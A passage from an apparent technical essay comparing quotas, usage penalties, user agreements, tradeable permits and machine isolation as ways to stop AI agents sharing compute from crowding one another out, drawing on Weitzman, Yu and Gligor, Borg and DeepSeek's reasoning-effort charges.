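With v = 2, d = 6 and twenty agents, the penalty is better by 0.21 if the agents' needs are independent, because their errors mostly cancel out and the agents that need most can use most. If their needs rise and fall together, the quota is better by 0.5, as with a single agent. The two remedies are equal when the correlation between the agents' needs is about 0.3. The penalty may therefore suit a service whose customers have unrelated tasks, while quotas suit copies of one model that start the same kind of job at the same time.

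### When the operator doesn't know who does the harm

Weitzman assumes that the operator charges one fixed price per unit. Economists have since objected that a price schedule, which could rise with use, can do better than either a fixed price or a quota. Kang's *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), which takes its main title from Weitzman's paper, lets the regulator choose any such schedule. In its model, the regulator knows the average harm per unit but not which users cause more than average.

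Kang's regulator chooses the policy with the best worst case. In the worst case, the heaviest users cause nearly all the harm, so the outcome depends on the largest amount anyone uses. A ceiling lowers that amount without affecting anyone below the ceiling. Charging lighter users would reduce their use without improving the worst case, so the best policy is a ceiling with no charge below it. But if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do less harm per unit, the best policy is a uniform charge equal to the average harm.

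The uncertainty in Kang's model resembles the uncertainty caused by accounting gaps in Linux, which may record one second of processor time for an agent while a crash reporter does more than a hundred seconds of unrecorded work on its behalf. An operator who can't tell which agents cause such work has a reason to prefer a quota, although the quota still limits only the recorded part. Guarding against the worst case makes sense on a machine that processes other people's payments, but it may be too cautious for a batch of training jobs that can be rerun.

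Uncertainty about the resource can favour charges. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a later result by Weitzman that a tax on catches works better than a quota when the regulator doesn't know how many fish there will be. A quota set for a good year can let boats catch every fish in a bad one, whereas a tax can leave a chosen number uncaught. The tax works because fish become harder to catch as they become scarce, so boats stop earlier. A queue similarly gets slower as it fills, but a connection table doesn't, so the result probably doesn't extend to connection tables.

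Several operators may also send agents to the same outside service. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) found that when pollution crosses borders, the original rule still applies to each government's choice between a price and a quantity, provided the governments' uncertainties are independent. Each government applies the rule using the harm to its own territory. An operator suffers little when a public website slows down, so for the operator d is close to zero and a small charge looks sufficient, even though the website may be close to failing and need a firm limit. Websites therefore have a reason to set their own limits rather than leave the choice to operators.

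### User agreements

Yu and Gligor (1988), in *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*, define denial of service as authorised users making a service unavailable to other authorised users for longer than its advertised waiting time. The definition doesn't require an attacker or a broken permission, so it covers well-behaved agents that crowd one another out. According to Yu and Gligor, the most common sources of harmful dependence between users are missing quotas, quotas that users can get around, and poor handling of users who reach their quota.

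They also argue that quotas and fair scheduling alone can't prevent denial of service. Suppose a service has ten units of memory and two users, each with a quota of six. User A holds six units and never releases them. User B holds four and asks for two more, which is within its quota, but no memory is free, so B waits forever no matter how fair the service is.

Yu and Gligor therefore add "user agreements", which are rules about what users do outside the service. Their example, a program that hands out resources, needs three conditions:

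1. **Fairness.** A request that keeps getting chances to proceed must eventually proceed.
2. **Simultaneity.** If the things a request needs keep becoming available separately, they must eventually be available together.
3. **User agreement.** While a request is waiting, users must keep releasing resources until there is enough for it.

Yu and Gligor prove that under these conditions, every valid request eventually finishes. The service can enforce the first two conditions itself but can't make a user release anything. The proof doesn't limit how long a request waits, so a wait of several hours would satisfy it.

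An impact penalty can encourage agents to keep such an agreement by rewarding them for releasing what they no longer need. Yu and Gligor suggest enforcing the agreement instead, by checking users' programs in advance or, where that is impractical, running separate code that checks each request before it reaches the service. Operators can't check an agent's program in advance, because the model writes its commands as it works. But they can enforce part of the agreement without the agent's cooperation by taking memory back from sandboxes that stay idle past a time limit.

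DeepSeek already uses a written agreement of this kind. Its agents build training environments for other agents, and their instructions include rules to limit the load those environments place on shared machines. Huang and colleagues report that an internal platform also checks the quality of the finished environments. This check matters because ClashBench found that a written instruction to protect other programs' work reduces conflicts only modestly.

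Agreements are harder to enforce among strangers on the internet. Meadows, in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*, points out that an attacker can tie up a server before the two sides have identified themselves, so the server can't rely on rules about who may do what. A public website has the same problem with an agent that doesn't log in.

### Combining the remedies

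A quota and a penalty can make up for each other's weaknesses. On the gateway, a hard limit on the agents' total use would keep some entries free for everyone else, and a penalty on use below that limit would give agents a reason to close idle connections. If the agents didn't respond to the penalty, the limit would still protect other users.

DeepSeek already charges for one resource in training, the tokens its models use for reasoning. The prompt states an effort level b between 1 and 100, and the training software deducts

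min(C, k(b) × tokens/L)

from the reward, where L is a reference length and C is the most it can deduct. The charge k(b) falls exponentially as the effort level rises. If it fell by a factor of e every 25 levels, a token at level 75 would cost 37% of what it costs at level 50. After training, DeepSeek's customers can choose between levels 50, 75 and 100.

The model learns to respond to an effort level given as a number in its prompt, so an operator can change its behaviour without retraining it, and could in principle lower the level when the servers are busy. The cap on the deduction also shows why a penalty needs a quota behind it. Once a response is long enough for the deduction to reach the cap, C, further tokens add no penalty, and only a hard limit can stop the response from getting longer.

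Weitzman mentions another combination, in which the regulator fixes the total and users trade shares of it. A platform could issue 240,000 permits for connection-table entries and give each of five agents 48,000. When four agents were idle, the fifth could borrow some of their permits and run at full speed. The table would still have room for other users, but the platform would have to run the exchange and take back permits that agents hoarded.

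Spare capacity helps with legitimate bursts, which neither limits nor charges handle well. Running the queueing server at 78% load instead of 95% requires about 21% more servers and cuts the mean response time from two seconds to less than half a second. Spare capacity doesn't help much against an endless process, which will eventually fill any amount of free space, or against a command that crashes the kernel.

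Separate machines protect against both, but they cost more. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines, which it manages in groups called cells. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015) reports that separating production jobs from other work would have required 20–30% more machines in a typical cell, and that giving large users their own cells would have required about 20–150% more. Those jobs weren't AI agents. Separating agents may cost even more, because their sandboxes are mostly idle and so gain more from sharing machines.

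Separate kernels on the same machine are a cheaper compromise. DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. Neither number is a hard limit, but giving every sandbox its own kernel may reduce how many fit on a machine by about three quarters.

Some separation can even increase the number of containers a machine can run. DeepSeek later divided each machine into several virtual machines, each tied to its own group of processors and the memory closest to them, and ran many containers inside each one. This reduced competition for kernel locks and confined memory shortages and crashes to a single virtual machine. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that a machine could then run more than 2,500 containers without measurable slowdown, up from roughly 1,000 under similar workloads. An operator can therefore try this before paying for separate machines, and use quotas and charges for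 the resources that containers in each virtual machine still share.
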